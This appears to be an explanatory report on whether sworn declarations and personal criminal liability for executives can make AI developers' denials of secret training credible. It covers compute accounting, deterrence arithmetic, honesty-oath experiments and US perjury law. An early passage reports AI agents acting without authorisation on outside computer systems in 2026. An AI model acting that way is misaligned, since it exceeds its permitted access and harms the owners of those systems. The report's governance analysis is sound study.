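# Sworn statements and personal executive liability for claims that an AI developer has not trained or deployed a model

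## What is a declaration of refraining, and why would anyone ask for one?

A declaration of refraining is a signed statement that the signer's organisation has not done, or is not doing, a specified thing. For example, a bidder for a public contract may have to sign a statement that it has not fixed its price with its rivals. A company that develops artificial intelligence could sign one saying that it has not trained, released or privately used a certain kind of model. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim, so in some legal systems an individual who signs one knowing it is false can go to prison.

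Suppose two AI companies agree not to train any model above a certain size for six months. Each would gain by secretly training one while the other waits, and each knows this about the other. Neither can inspect the other's data centres. What could one company provide that would give the other a reason to believe it is keeping the agreement?

Real events have come close to this case. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted without authorisation on outside computer systems. OpenAI's halt lasted two weeks and Anthropic's several, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The public learned of both halts from the companies themselves. The word "pause" may also suggest a broader halt than took place. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging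 Face Breach* describes a halt in one kind of training for the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run of that kind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

Agreements between developers are also under discussion. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that the leading companies could agree to limit the rate of progress. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of such companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm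 on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead, and that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

### Why an absence is hard to show

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the computer runs through enormous amounts of data or practice tasks and adjusts the weights a little at a time. Laws and proposals usually measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The industry calls these operations, and the chips that perform them, "compute". Deployment means giving people outside the company access to the finished model, while internal use means running it only inside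 the company. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

Customers notice when a developer releases a new model, but training and internal use are harder to detect. Training can take place on the same chips and in the same buildings that serve customers, and it produces a file. Internal use may leave no trace outside the company. It has also become valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A developer could therefore keep a model from every customer and still use it to get ahead. The pause proposed in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for American regulation, also covers internal models.

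It is also harder to prove that a training run did not happen than to prove that one did. A log, a saved copy of the weights or an engineer's message about last night's results can be enough to show that a run happened, but a clean log from one data centre leaves open what happened in the next one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement on which evidence and arguments can bear. "We trained no such model" is falsifiable, but evidence for it has to cover everything the company's computers did.

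A little arithmetic shows how complete that account must be. Let *C* be all the chip-hours available to a company during the pause (one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour). Let *A* be the chip-hours that outsiders have confirmed went to permitted work, and *T* the chip-hours that a forbidden run would need. Outsiders can rule out a violation only if

*C* − *A* < *T*.

In an illustrative case with round numbers, a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, and the agreement forbids any run above 10^26 operations. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so *C* is 438 million chip-hours. A run at the limit needs about 28 million of them, or 6% of the total. If the company accounts for 93% of its computing, the other 7% is enough to hide the run.

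Researchers call this method compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it as keeping a registry of what the chips did, letting a verifier check the registry, and then showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a way to catch omissions. The chips' software would issue a certificate for each job, stating how much computing it used. If the verifier separately knows the company's total computing, the certificates will add up to that total only if the company hands over all of them.

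Each term in the inequality is open to dispute, however. *C* has to include chips that the company rents or conceals. Scher and Thiergart point out that many modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, might do a large training run together, so a verifier may have to watch even fairly small data centres. *T* shrinks as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing, at least if the agreement is about capability. Confirming *A* could mean re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

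Special hardware might help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and sign claims about it without exposing trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proof that certain operations were not performed among the things such a design could support, again through compute accounting. But the guarantee Petrie and colleagues describe is that no model above a threshold was ever trained on a particular set of these devices, so it would not cover training on other chips. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research before use, but that physical inspection could start at once, given political will and access to the buildings.

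Another approach is to replace the denial with a positive claim. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could impose a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. An auditor would then check that this is happening, which is easier than checking that training is not. The scheme still needs some denials, because a company could route useful work through a friendly customer or save customers' data to train on later. Companies would therefore also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data that customers leave behind.

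A signed statement looks attractive mainly because it needs no new chips or inspectors, it exposes no secrets, and an executive could sign one tomorrow.

### What kinds of signed statement are there?

An attestation is any formal signed statement of fact on which others are meant to rely. Attestations differ a great deal in what happens to a signer who lies. The main kinds, roughly from the greatest legal force to the least, are these:

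1. An affidavit is a written statement that the signer swears to be true before someone with authority to take oaths, usually a notary. A knowing lie in it can be perjury, a crime whose elements prosecutors must prove one by one.
2. A statement under penalty of perjury does the same work without the notary. The signer adds a set form of words, a date and a signature. Section 1746 of title 28 of the United States Code gives such a statement the force of an affidavit for most federal purposes.
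3. An unsworn certification is a signed assurance with no oath and no mention of perjury, often a box and a signature line on an official form. If it goes to a government body, a knowing lie can still be a false-statement offence, which needs no oath.
4. A contractual warranty is a term in which one party guarantees to the other that a fact is true. If it is untrue the other party can claim compensation, normally without having to show that anyone lied. The company pays, and the person who signed for it usually risks nothing personally.
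5. A public pledge is an announcement to the world at large, such as the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, on which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report. Laws against deceiving consumers or investors reach some false pledges, but as a rule nobody can sue merely because a company changed its mind.

This ranking is only approximate. American federal law sets the same ordinary maximum, five years in prison, for perjury and for false statements to the government, so an affidavit may carry little more risk than a certification on an agency's form. Who receives the statement can matter more than its title. If our two companies simply exchange letters, no government body is involved and the false-statement offence would not apply. Adding the words "under penalty of perjury" to a private letter may not help either, because those words generally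 have force only where some law or official proceeding calls for the statement. The companies could then rely only on contract and fraud law. They would probably need a public authority to receive the declarations to put an executive at risk of prison for the lie itself.

### "We have not", "we are not" and "we will not"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath before a U.S. Senate subcommittee, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. An open letter had recently called for a six-month moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Altman would pause. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it, that it was "not currently training what will be GPT-5", and that it had no plans to do so in the next six months.

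At an MIT event that April, Altman had already said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports. He made much the same denial to the Senate a month later. It gave senators no more information about OpenAI's data centres, but this time Altman could have been prosecuted for perjury if he had lied.

"We have not trained or deployed the model" is a claim about a period that has already ended, so later events cannot change whether it was true when the executive signed it. "We are not training or deploying the model" is also a statement of fact, but it covers only the moment of signing. A company could stop a training run on Monday, sign on Tuesday and start again on Wednesday without having lied. The past tense is therefore more useful for a six-month agreement, provided that the statement names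 a starting date and the executive signs again at intervals.

"We will not" is a promise, and the only existing fact it can misstate is the signer's intention. If the signer means to keep the promise and the company breaks it a month later, the company may owe compensation under a contract, but the signer did not lie. The signer did lie if they already intended to break the promise when they signed. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held company directors liable for deceit because they had raised money for one stated purpose while intending to spend it on another. The court reasoned that a person's state of mind is a fact. But it is hard to prove what someone intended on the day of signing, and a company can nearly always say that circumstances changed.

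Anthropic once pledged to stop training if its models reached a certain threshold and it could not be certain that they would be safe. It later dropped the pledge, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Withdrawing the pledge does not show that it was insincere when Anthropic made it. Altman's "we don't have plans" was weaker still, because it described only what OpenAI intended that day. OpenAI could have made new plans the next morning without making the testimony false.

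The threat of punishment for lying does little to hold a company to a promise about the future. It can apply to the same conduct later if an executive must sign a statement every month or quarter that the company has kept the promise so far. A company that had broken the promise would then need an executive willing to sign a false statement about what it had already done.

### What could a signature add?

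After an executive signs a declaration, a rival company knows no more about what the developer's chips were doing than it did before. By contrast, the outside evaluators whom Amodei has proposed and ABC News describes, with offices and company laptops, may see some of that activity.

Signing a declaration gives an executive a personal stake in whether it is true. If a company breaks an agreement and pays damages, the loss falls mostly on its shareholders, and the lead it gained may be worth far more. An executive who signs a false declaration could lose their career and perhaps spend several years in prison, and has to hope that every engineer who knew of the training run keeps quiet. This report examines whether that personal risk can give a denial some credibility even when nobody can check it directly.

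How much a declaration is worth depends on the expected penalty, which is what the signer would lose if punished, multiplied by the chance of being found out and the chance of then being punished. Personal liability raises the loss but does much less to raise the chance of discovery, and a covert training run, one that the company has promised or declared it is not carrying out, is designed to be hard to discover. The AI Futures Project suggests that if a government were willing to impose harsh penalties, combining them with staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides up its computing.

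## When does a signature make a denial more believable?

Signing could make a denial more believable in two ways. The signer may fear being punished if a lie comes out, or swearing may itself make lying harder, even for someone who expects to get away with it. Simple arithmetic shows when the fear of punishment is enough to deter lying, and economists and psychologists have tested the effect of the oath in experiments.

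### The signer's choice

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed crime in the way that economists analyse other choices. What matters to a would-be offender, on this view, is the chance that the authorities will discover the offence and secure a conviction, and the size and form of the punishment. An executive who thinks this way will sign a false declaration if

*G* > *p* × *c* × *L*.

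Here *G* is the signer's gain from the lie, *p* is the chance that someone discovers it, *c* is the chance of punishment after discovery, and *L* is the signer's loss if punished. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose punishment would cost an executive the equivalent of $40 million, counting lost earnings and whatever they would pay to stay out of prison. Suppose also that 30% of lies are discovered, and half of those are punished. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $6 million, so the executive would lie for a gain of $10 million but not for $5 million. If punishment also means giving back the gain, the lie is profitable only if the gain exceeds about $7.1 million.

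In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery deters as well as doubling the punishment, but there are practical reasons to prefer raising the chance of discovery. Prison terms have a limit, and someone who takes risks readily may hardly notice the difference between five years and ten if both seem unlikely. Prosecutors and courts may also hesitate over a very harsh sentence, so raising *L* may lower *c*.

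*G* is what the signer personally gains by lying rather than taking one of the alternatives, and it may be a small part of the company's gain. The forbidden training run may be over by the time the declaration is due. Refusing to sign would not undo the run and might reveal it, so *G* includes everything the signer would lose through exposure. The penalty therefore probably works best early, when an executive is still deciding whether to allow the run and knows they will have to sign a declaration later.

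### What the reader learns

A rival or a regulator who receives the declaration cannot see into the signer's mind, but may have a rough idea of how companies behave. Suppose that a share *h* of companies comply with the agreement and always sign. The others have broken it, and a share *s* of these violators sign anyway. After seeing a signature, the reader should believe that the company is complying with probability

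*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It divides the true signatures by all the signatures.

Suppose that 70 of 100 companies comply, so *h* is 0.7. If the penalty is weak and nine in ten violators sign falsely, the reader receives 70 true declarations and 27 false ones. The reader's confidence that a given signer complies rises from 70% to only about 72%. If the penalty deters most violators and only two in ten of them sign, the number of false declarations falls to 6, and confidence rises to about 92%.

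A signature multiplies the odds of compliance by 1/*s*. When *s* is 0.2, the odds grow fivefold, whatever the reader believed before. A suspicious rival that had put the chance of compliance at 30% would raise that to 68%, which may still be too low to justify holding back its own training.

The share *s* connects the reader's problem to the signer's because it is the share of violators for whom *G* is larger than the expected penalty. If violators faced no penalty and had no scruples, all of them would sign, and the reader would learn nothing from the signature. Economists call this "cheap talk". *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with models of persuasion, in which the reader can verify what the speaker says and the penalty for lying is infinite. A declaration about a secret training run falls somewhere between the two, because the reader cannot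 check it but a liar risks a penalty.

A duty to sign can also raise *h*. In the example with the strong penalty, 24 of the 30 violators are unwilling to lie. If half of those 24 comply with the agreement because refusing to sign would look bad, there will be 82 honest companies and still 6 false signatures, so belief that a signed denial is true rises to 93%. More importantly, 12 fewer companies will have broken the agreement.

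All this assumes that readers know roughly how much the signer stands to lose. A penalty may deter the signer without reassuring a foreign rival if nobody outside the country believes it would be imposed. In 2002, American regulators made the heads of the largest companies swear that their accounts were accurate. Investors' reactions are one real-world test of whether readers update as the formula predicts.

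### What a refusal reveals

If every honest company signs, any company that refuses has something to hide. The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman worked out the general version of this argument in 1981 for information that readers can verify. Whoever has the best news discloses it, so readers think worse of everyone who stays silent. Whoever has the next-best news then has a reason to disclose it too, and this continues until only those with the worst news stay silent.

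Honest companies may have reasons to refuse, though. A chief executive may not know what every research team has done. The wording may be vague enough that a lawyer advises against signing, or the signer may fear being prosecuted by mistake. Suppose a tenth of the honest companies, 7 out of 70, refuse for such reasons.

| | True and false signatures | Chance that a signer complies | Chance that a refuser is a violator |
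|---|---|---|---|
| All honest companies sign, weak penalty (*s* = 0.9) | 70 and 27 | 72% | 100% |
| All honest companies sign, strong penalty (*s* = 0.2) | 70 and 6 | 92% | 100% |
| A tenth of honest companies refuse, weak penalty | 63 and 27 | 70% | 30% |
| A tenth of honest companies refuse, strong penalty | 63 and 6 | 91% | 77% |

With the strong penalty, refusal is still a bad sign, but nearly a quarter of the companies that refuse are innocent. With the weak penalty, honest companies and violators refuse at the same rate, so neither a refusal nor a signature changes the reader's initial estimate of 70%.

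Making the punishment harsher, which raises *L*, can also deter some honest executives from signing. If *e* is the chance that a court wrongly punishes an honest signer, an honest executive will refuse when *e* × *L* is larger than the benefit of signing. Precise wording and a rule that punishes only knowing lies both keep *e* small. A law can also make signing compulsory, but some honest executives will then presumably add so many qualifications that the reader learns little.

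### Why punish a person and not the company?

Suppose that a false declaration is worth $500 million to a company, that the fine for it is $1 billion, and that the company has a 15% chance of being caught and fined, as before. The expected fine is $150 million, so lying is profitable. The fine would have to exceed about $3.3 billion to make lying unprofitable. If the company has only $2 billion, no fine can deter it, because it cannot lose more than it has.

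Now suppose the executive who must sign would gain $5 million from the lie, through a bonus or the value of their shares. Their expected penalty is $6 million, so they refuse, even though the company would gain enormously from a signature. A personal penalty works here because the person who takes the risk receives only a small part of the reward. The company also cannot give back time spent in prison.

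The company could close the gap by offering the executive another $2 million, a small sum next to the $500 million it gains from the lie. But it cannot put such a bargain in an enforceable contract, and any record of it would help a prosecutor, which raises both *p* and *c*. A promotion or a generous grant of shares is harder to trace. A founder who owns a tenth of the company gains $50 million from the same lie, far more than the $6 million expected penalty. Personal liability may therefore deter owners less than it deters salaried managers, at least where money is the motive. People who think they are racing to build the most important technology in history may count the company's lead as part of their own gain.

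A company that can choose who signs needs only one willing person. It might pick someone close to retirement with little career left to lose, or someone who knows nothing about the training run and so can sign without knowingly lying. This is harder to do if the law specifies which officer must sign.

### Who ends up paying?

Companies routinely protect their executives against the costs of being sued or prosecuted, which reduces *L*. Under indemnification, the company agrees to pay an officer's legal bills and sometimes the damages or fines. Under directors' and officers' insurance, an insurer covers similar costs.

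In the running example, suppose $15 million of the $40 million loss is legal bills and damages that an insurer will pay. *L* falls to $25 million and the expected penalty falls to $3.75 million. The executive who would have refused to lie for $5 million now signs the false denial. Good lawyers paid for by the insurer may also reduce *c*.

The law limits when a company can indemnify its officers. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed their conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A deliberate liar should fail these tests, but the company can still pay for the defence during the case if the officer promises to repay the money should they turn out not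 to be entitled to it. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has reached a final judgment, so an officer who settles earlier may keep the cover.

Even if a company or insurer covers an executive's financial losses, the prison sentence and the damage to reputation remain part of *L*. Legislators can also bar companies from covering fines. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, forbids a company to pay a fine imposed on one of its officers under the act. A similar rule for declarations of refraining would keep *L* high for liars. Removing protection from honest signers as well would be a mistake, because more of them would refuse to sign. It seems better to let companies pay to defend an officer who made an honest error, and to make the officer repay everything if convicted of a knowing lie.

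### Does an oath work without a penalty?

Most oaths come with a threat. In ancient Greece, people who swore falsely expected the gods to punish them. To find out what an oath does without that threat, researchers ask people to swear to be honest and then give them a chance to lie for money without consequences.

In *Truth-telling under Oath*, by Jacquemet and colleagues, 240 senders each saw a die roll and reported it to a partner, who then picked a number. If the number matched the roll, both players received the same amount (20 points in three of the game's four versions). Otherwise, they received other amounts that only the sender knew in advance. In one version, a successful lie gave the sender 21 points and the partner 15. Before the game, half of the senders were given a form headed "solemn oath", on which they could swear on their honour to tell the truth throughout. They could decline,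 but 115 of the 120 signed.

The oath's effect depended on how the instructions were worded. When they used neutral language, selfish lies fell only from 41.7% of messages to 36.7% under oath, and the change in lying overall was not statistically significant. When they called a false message a lie, selfish lies fell from 35.0% to 16.7%, and lies of all kinds from 25.4% to 17.1%. People who lied under oath with the neutral instructions took longer to do so, a median of 37 seconds against 31, which suggests they knew they were lying but felt that the game allowed it. The difference between the two wordings may be smaller than this, however, because the oath did reduce lying under neutral instructions in extra sessions where each person made just one decision. Still, an executive who signs a declaration written in technical language might be able to excuse a false statement in the same way.

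An oath may also have little effect on the people most inclined to lie. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (2019), the same research group had 129 people earn money by sorting numbers and then declare their income for a 35% tax, which went to a wildlife charity. On average, people declared 49.0% of their income without an oath and 63.2% with one. The share who declared everything rose from 25.4% to 50%, but the share who declared less than a tenth barely changed, from 20.6% to 16.7%. Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that the oath changes the behaviour of people who are wavering. As some further evidence, they report that people who declared part of their income took about 85 seconds to decide, against 44 for the most honest group and 51 for the least honest. When a second set of participants made the same declaration five times, the partial liars kept changing their answers.

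An oath could have more effect on an executive who suspects a hidden training run and would prefer not to ask about it than on a company that has planned and hidden one, because the executive may still be wavering and the company is not.

The finding about determined liars is weaker than it looks, because the two percentages represent 13 and 11 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Other experiments suggest that there is one. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (2021) reports that an oath made online workers much less likely to tell the biggest lie available, that they had tossed ten heads.

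The largest test of oaths so far also found some effect on people who cheated as much as they could. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a similar tax game online. Participants earned 49 pence on average, reported their earnings and paid 35% of that reported amount to the Red Cross. A control group took no oath, and the others saw one of 21 oaths that experts had proposed and voted on. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*.

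On average, people declared 82.3% of their income without an oath and 86.2% with one. Ten of the oaths raised the share declared by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective was a plain promise to be honest about the specific figure participants were about to report, their final income from the sorting task. It cut the share of people who cheated from 31.3% to 18.5%, and the share who reported no income at all from 9.4% to 4.8%. A reminder that misreporting was forbidden was nearly as effective. Neither swearing "upon my honor" nor appeals to trust, empathy or the participant's honest character had a credible effect.

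This favours declarations that name the conduct over those that rely on solemn language. "We have not trained a model above this size since this date" seems likely to work better than a general pledge of integrity. However, the evidence for the ranking is not strong. None of the oaths did significantly better than the plainest one after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and the experts they asked were poor at predicting which would work best. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a separate series of studies, also found a small effect on average, and in one of those studies people who took the oath cheated more.

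Zickfeld's participants declared 87.4% of their income if they took the oath just before reporting, and 85.0% if they took it before the sorting task. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made little difference on average, but the most successful oath raised compliance by 12.6 points when people retyped it and by 5.0 when they ticked a box.

Having people sign a statement of truth at the top of a form instead of the bottom does not appear to make them more honest. A 2012 paper reported that it did, and governments in several countries tried to use the result. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no effect in six studies with 5,794 people, including a close repeat of one of the original experiments. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote the 2020 one.

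The 2012 paper also relied on an experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper that year. In 2023 Data Colada's *Clusterfake* presented evidence of fraud in one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

The retracted claim was about where on a form people sign, so its failure does not show that signing is useless. Kristal and colleagues explicitly leave open whether signing has any effect. They mention two comparisons, one in each paper, between signing at the bottom of the form, as executives normally do, and not signing at all, and neither found a difference.

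Oaths may also affect the listener. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) had all the players in a game swear to tell the truth before they exchanged messages. The messages became more truthful, the players trusted them more, and successful coordination rose by nearly 50%. But players in a coordination game do well by making compatible choices, so even without an oath they have more reason to be honest with each other than rival AI developers do.

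### Would executives respond in the same way?

*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test, and it used students at a leading French business school. The students played the game with the die, and the instructions used the word "lie". The oath cut selfish lies by about 70%, from a rate of roughly a third without it. Without an oath, about 79% of the students told lies that made both players better off, and the oath reduced these by only 14%, which was not statistically significant. Students who lied under oath reported being less happy than those who told the truth, so the oath seems to have bothered them without changing what they did.

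A rival would see a false declaration as a selfish lie, but the executive who signs it may see it as a way to protect colleagues, shareholders and perhaps the country. The students' behaviour suggests that an oath does little to prevent lies that people believe help others.

The stakes are the most obvious difference between the laboratory and the boardroom. One way to include the effect of an oath in Becker's rule is to add a term *m* for how much the signer dislikes lying under oath. The executive then signs falsely if

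*G* > *m* + *p* × *c* × *L*.

In the large online test, a participant with average earnings could gain about 17 pence by declaring nothing. The best oath stopped roughly 13 people in every 100 from cheating for sums that small. So *m* is above zero for some people, but it might be too small to matter next to $5 million. It could also grow with the stakes, since people generally find a big lie harder to tell than a small one. Nobody has run the experiment with executives and millions of dollars. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not part of the online study, told Scientific American that researchers still need to test the successful oaths in real settings.

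Other differences probably weaken the oath further. Participants decided alone, minutes after swearing, and most had never seen the form before. An executive signs many documents, often after lawyers have settled the wording and others have supplied the facts, and a quarterly declaration may become routine. Most of the experiments also tested a promise to be honest, made before people had decided what to report, whereas an executive signs a denial after the conduct it covers, when a guilty signer already has something to hide.

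Jacquemet and colleagues suggest testing fines and prison for perjury on the committed liars whom their oath did not affect. They also warn that people who would have told the truth because they had sworn to may start calculating whether to lie once a punishment is attached. In that case, *m* would shrink as *L* grows.

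## What must be proved before a false signer can be punished?

In the signer's calculation, *c* is the chance of punishment once someone has discovered the lie. It can be low even when everyone agrees that a forbidden training run took place, because an American prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the statement was false as worded and that the executive knew this when signing. Usually the prosecutor must also show that the lie could have influenced whoever received it, though the details depend on the crime.

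### Four crimes that might apply

Perjury, under section 1621 of title 18 of the United States Code, is the oldest of the four. A person commits it by wilfully stating under oath something material that they do not believe to be true. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Perjury* (2024) records that Congress extended the section in 1976 to written statements under penalty of perjury. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a government that wanted a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that a developer had not trained or deployed a model would need a federal law or rule that requires or permits a sworn statement on the matter. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual page *Perjury Cases* describes the case law on statements under penalty of perjury as extremely limited.

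Section 1623 covers false statements in court and grand jury proceedings. A violation is easier to prove because prosecutors need only show that the signer acted knowingly, and a single witness can be enough. The section would not apply to a declaration that a company files with an AI regulator, but it probably would apply if two developers had settled a lawsuit and filed their declarations with the judge supervising the settlement.

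Under section 1001, the general false-statement offence, the signer must have known, or chosen not to know, that the statement was false, and must have meant to deceive (Congressional Research Service, *False Statements and Perjury*, 2024). The agency must also have authority over the subject, so an executive who volunteers a false letter to an office with no power over AI training may have a defence.

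Section 1519 makes it a crime to falsify a document to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of a federal matter. Congress passed it in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals.

| Offence | Where it applies | State of mind | Must the lie be material? | Usual maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury (§ 1621) | Sworn statements, and statements under penalty of perjury, that federal law provides for | Wilful, and the signer does not believe the statement | Yes | 5 years |
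| False declaration (§ 1623) | Court and grand jury proceedings | Knowing | Yes | 5 years |
| False statement (§ 1001) | Matters within a federal body's authority | Knowing and wilful | Yes | 5 years |
| Falsifying records (§ 1519) | Documents that bear on a federal matter | Knowing, with intent to obstruct or influence | The text does not mention it | 20 years |

A statement is material if it could influence the decision of the body that receives it, even if nobody believed it. A declaration that helps a regulator decide which data centres to inspect would easily qualify. If the regulator only files declarations away, the defence can argue that there was no decision to influence.

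Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for any of these offences, normally counting from the day of the false statement. If a company keeps a training run secret for six years, an executive who signed only in the first year can no longer be charged. If the executive has to sign every quarter, each false statement starts its own five-year period, so prosecutors who learn of the run late can still charge the recent ones.

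Companies can commit these crimes too. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have convicted companies of false statements but rarely, if ever, of perjury. For a false statement, the fine can be up to twice the gain from the offence. A company that gained $500 million from a lie could be fined $1 billion, which was too little to deter the company in the earlier example.

### Does the 20-year offence cover routine forms?

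Eghbal Saffarinia, a senior official in the US housing department's watchdog office, oversaw its choice of computer contractors. He had to file a form every year listing most debts above $10,000, and on three of these forms he left out $80,000 borrowed from a friend whose company won work from the office. Prosecutors charged him under sections 1001 and 1519, and a jury convicted him on every count. On appeal, Saffarinia argued that section 1519 did not apply because the routine review of a form is neither an investigation nor the administration of a "matter".

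In *United States of America v. Eghbal Saffarinia* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the law requires a formal proceeding, because Congress had chosen broad words and included no such requirement. A regulator's routine review of declarations about AI training would be much like the review in that case, so on this reading a lie in a declaration could carry up to 20 years in prison.

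Other courts may not agree. Four criminal law scholars told the Supreme Court that the ruling denies people fair notice of what is a crime, according to Jones Day's *Criminal law scholars ask Supreme Court to overturn D.C. Circuit's over-broad interpretation*. The judges also quoted their own court's broad reading of another obstruction offence in *United States v. Fischer*, a reading the Supreme Court rejected six weeks later. But the Supreme Court refused to suspend the Saffarinia ruling that September, according to SCOTUSblog's *Saffarinia v. United States* (2024).

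Saffarinia was sentenced to a year and a day. According to the Cato Institute's *Saffarinia v. United States*, the government had considered dropping the section 1519 charges if he pleaded guilty under section 1001, and the recommended range would then probably have been zero to six months. An executive who estimates *L* from cases like this one would get a much smaller figure than the maximum sentences suggest.

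### Answers that are true but misleading

In 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath about his insolvent company. The lawyer asked whether Bronston had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he did not mention that he himself had kept an account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

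In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. Section 1621, the federal perjury statute, punishes people for what they state, not for what they imply, even if they mean to mislead. The justices thought that a lawyer who hears an evasive answer should ask another question. They also worried that witnesses might be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what their answers implied.

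Suppose a regulator asks whether a company has trained any model above the legal limit since January, and the chief executive replies, "Our last major training run ended in December." In fact, the company spent the spring training the same model much further, in many runs it considers minor. The answer suggests that no training has taken place since December, but it may be literally true, in which case it is not perjury. The regulator's remedy is to send the answer back and insist on a yes or no.

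A false denial can be hard to prosecute if the question is vague. "Training" might mean only the first and longest stage of building a model, or every later adjustment as well. OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026, for example, covered some kinds of training and not others. A fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction, but lesser ambiguity does not protect a signer who understood the question and lied. To prove this, prosecutors could try to use internal emails in which the signer calls the disputed work "training". Product names can also make a denial misleading. Altman told senators that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5". Nobody has shown that this was misleading, but a dishonest executive could say the same while the company trains a model it plans to sell under another name.

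*Bronston* arguably should give less protection to someone who signs a prepared declaration. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing true statements that create a false impression, because the speaker usually selects and arranges them. A company's lawyers also select and arrange the statements in a declaration. But the Court has since taken a literal approach to statements made outside court as well. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans told a debt collector that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Court held that a ban on "any false statement" to influence a federal bank insurer does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

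The Supreme Court also said in *Thompson* that context helps to decide whether a statement is false. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if the collector had asked whether he borrowed $269,000, the full balance on the bill. A regulator that writes precise questions is therefore in a stronger position than one that accepts whatever statement a company offers. Section 1001 may also cover more than the law in *Thompson*, since it prohibits concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". But prosecutors can use that part only if the signer had a legal duty to disclose the fact, and a law on declarations would have to create that duty.

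### Proving what the signer knew

Under section 1621, one person's word is not enough to prove that a sworn statement was false. Prosecutors need a second witness or trustworthy evidence that supports the first. If a single engineer reports a secret run and the company has deleted its logs, this two-witness rule could defeat a perjury charge. Courts do not apply the rule to section 1001, so prosecutors would probably charge a false statement instead. A large training run also involves many people and uses a great deal of electricity, so prosecutors are unlikely to have to rely on one person's memory to prove that it happened.

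Evidence that the executive knew about a training run may well depend on one person's memory, for example if the head of research mentioned it once, in a corridor. An executive may also have arranged not to find out. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the law treats some people who do this as if they knew.

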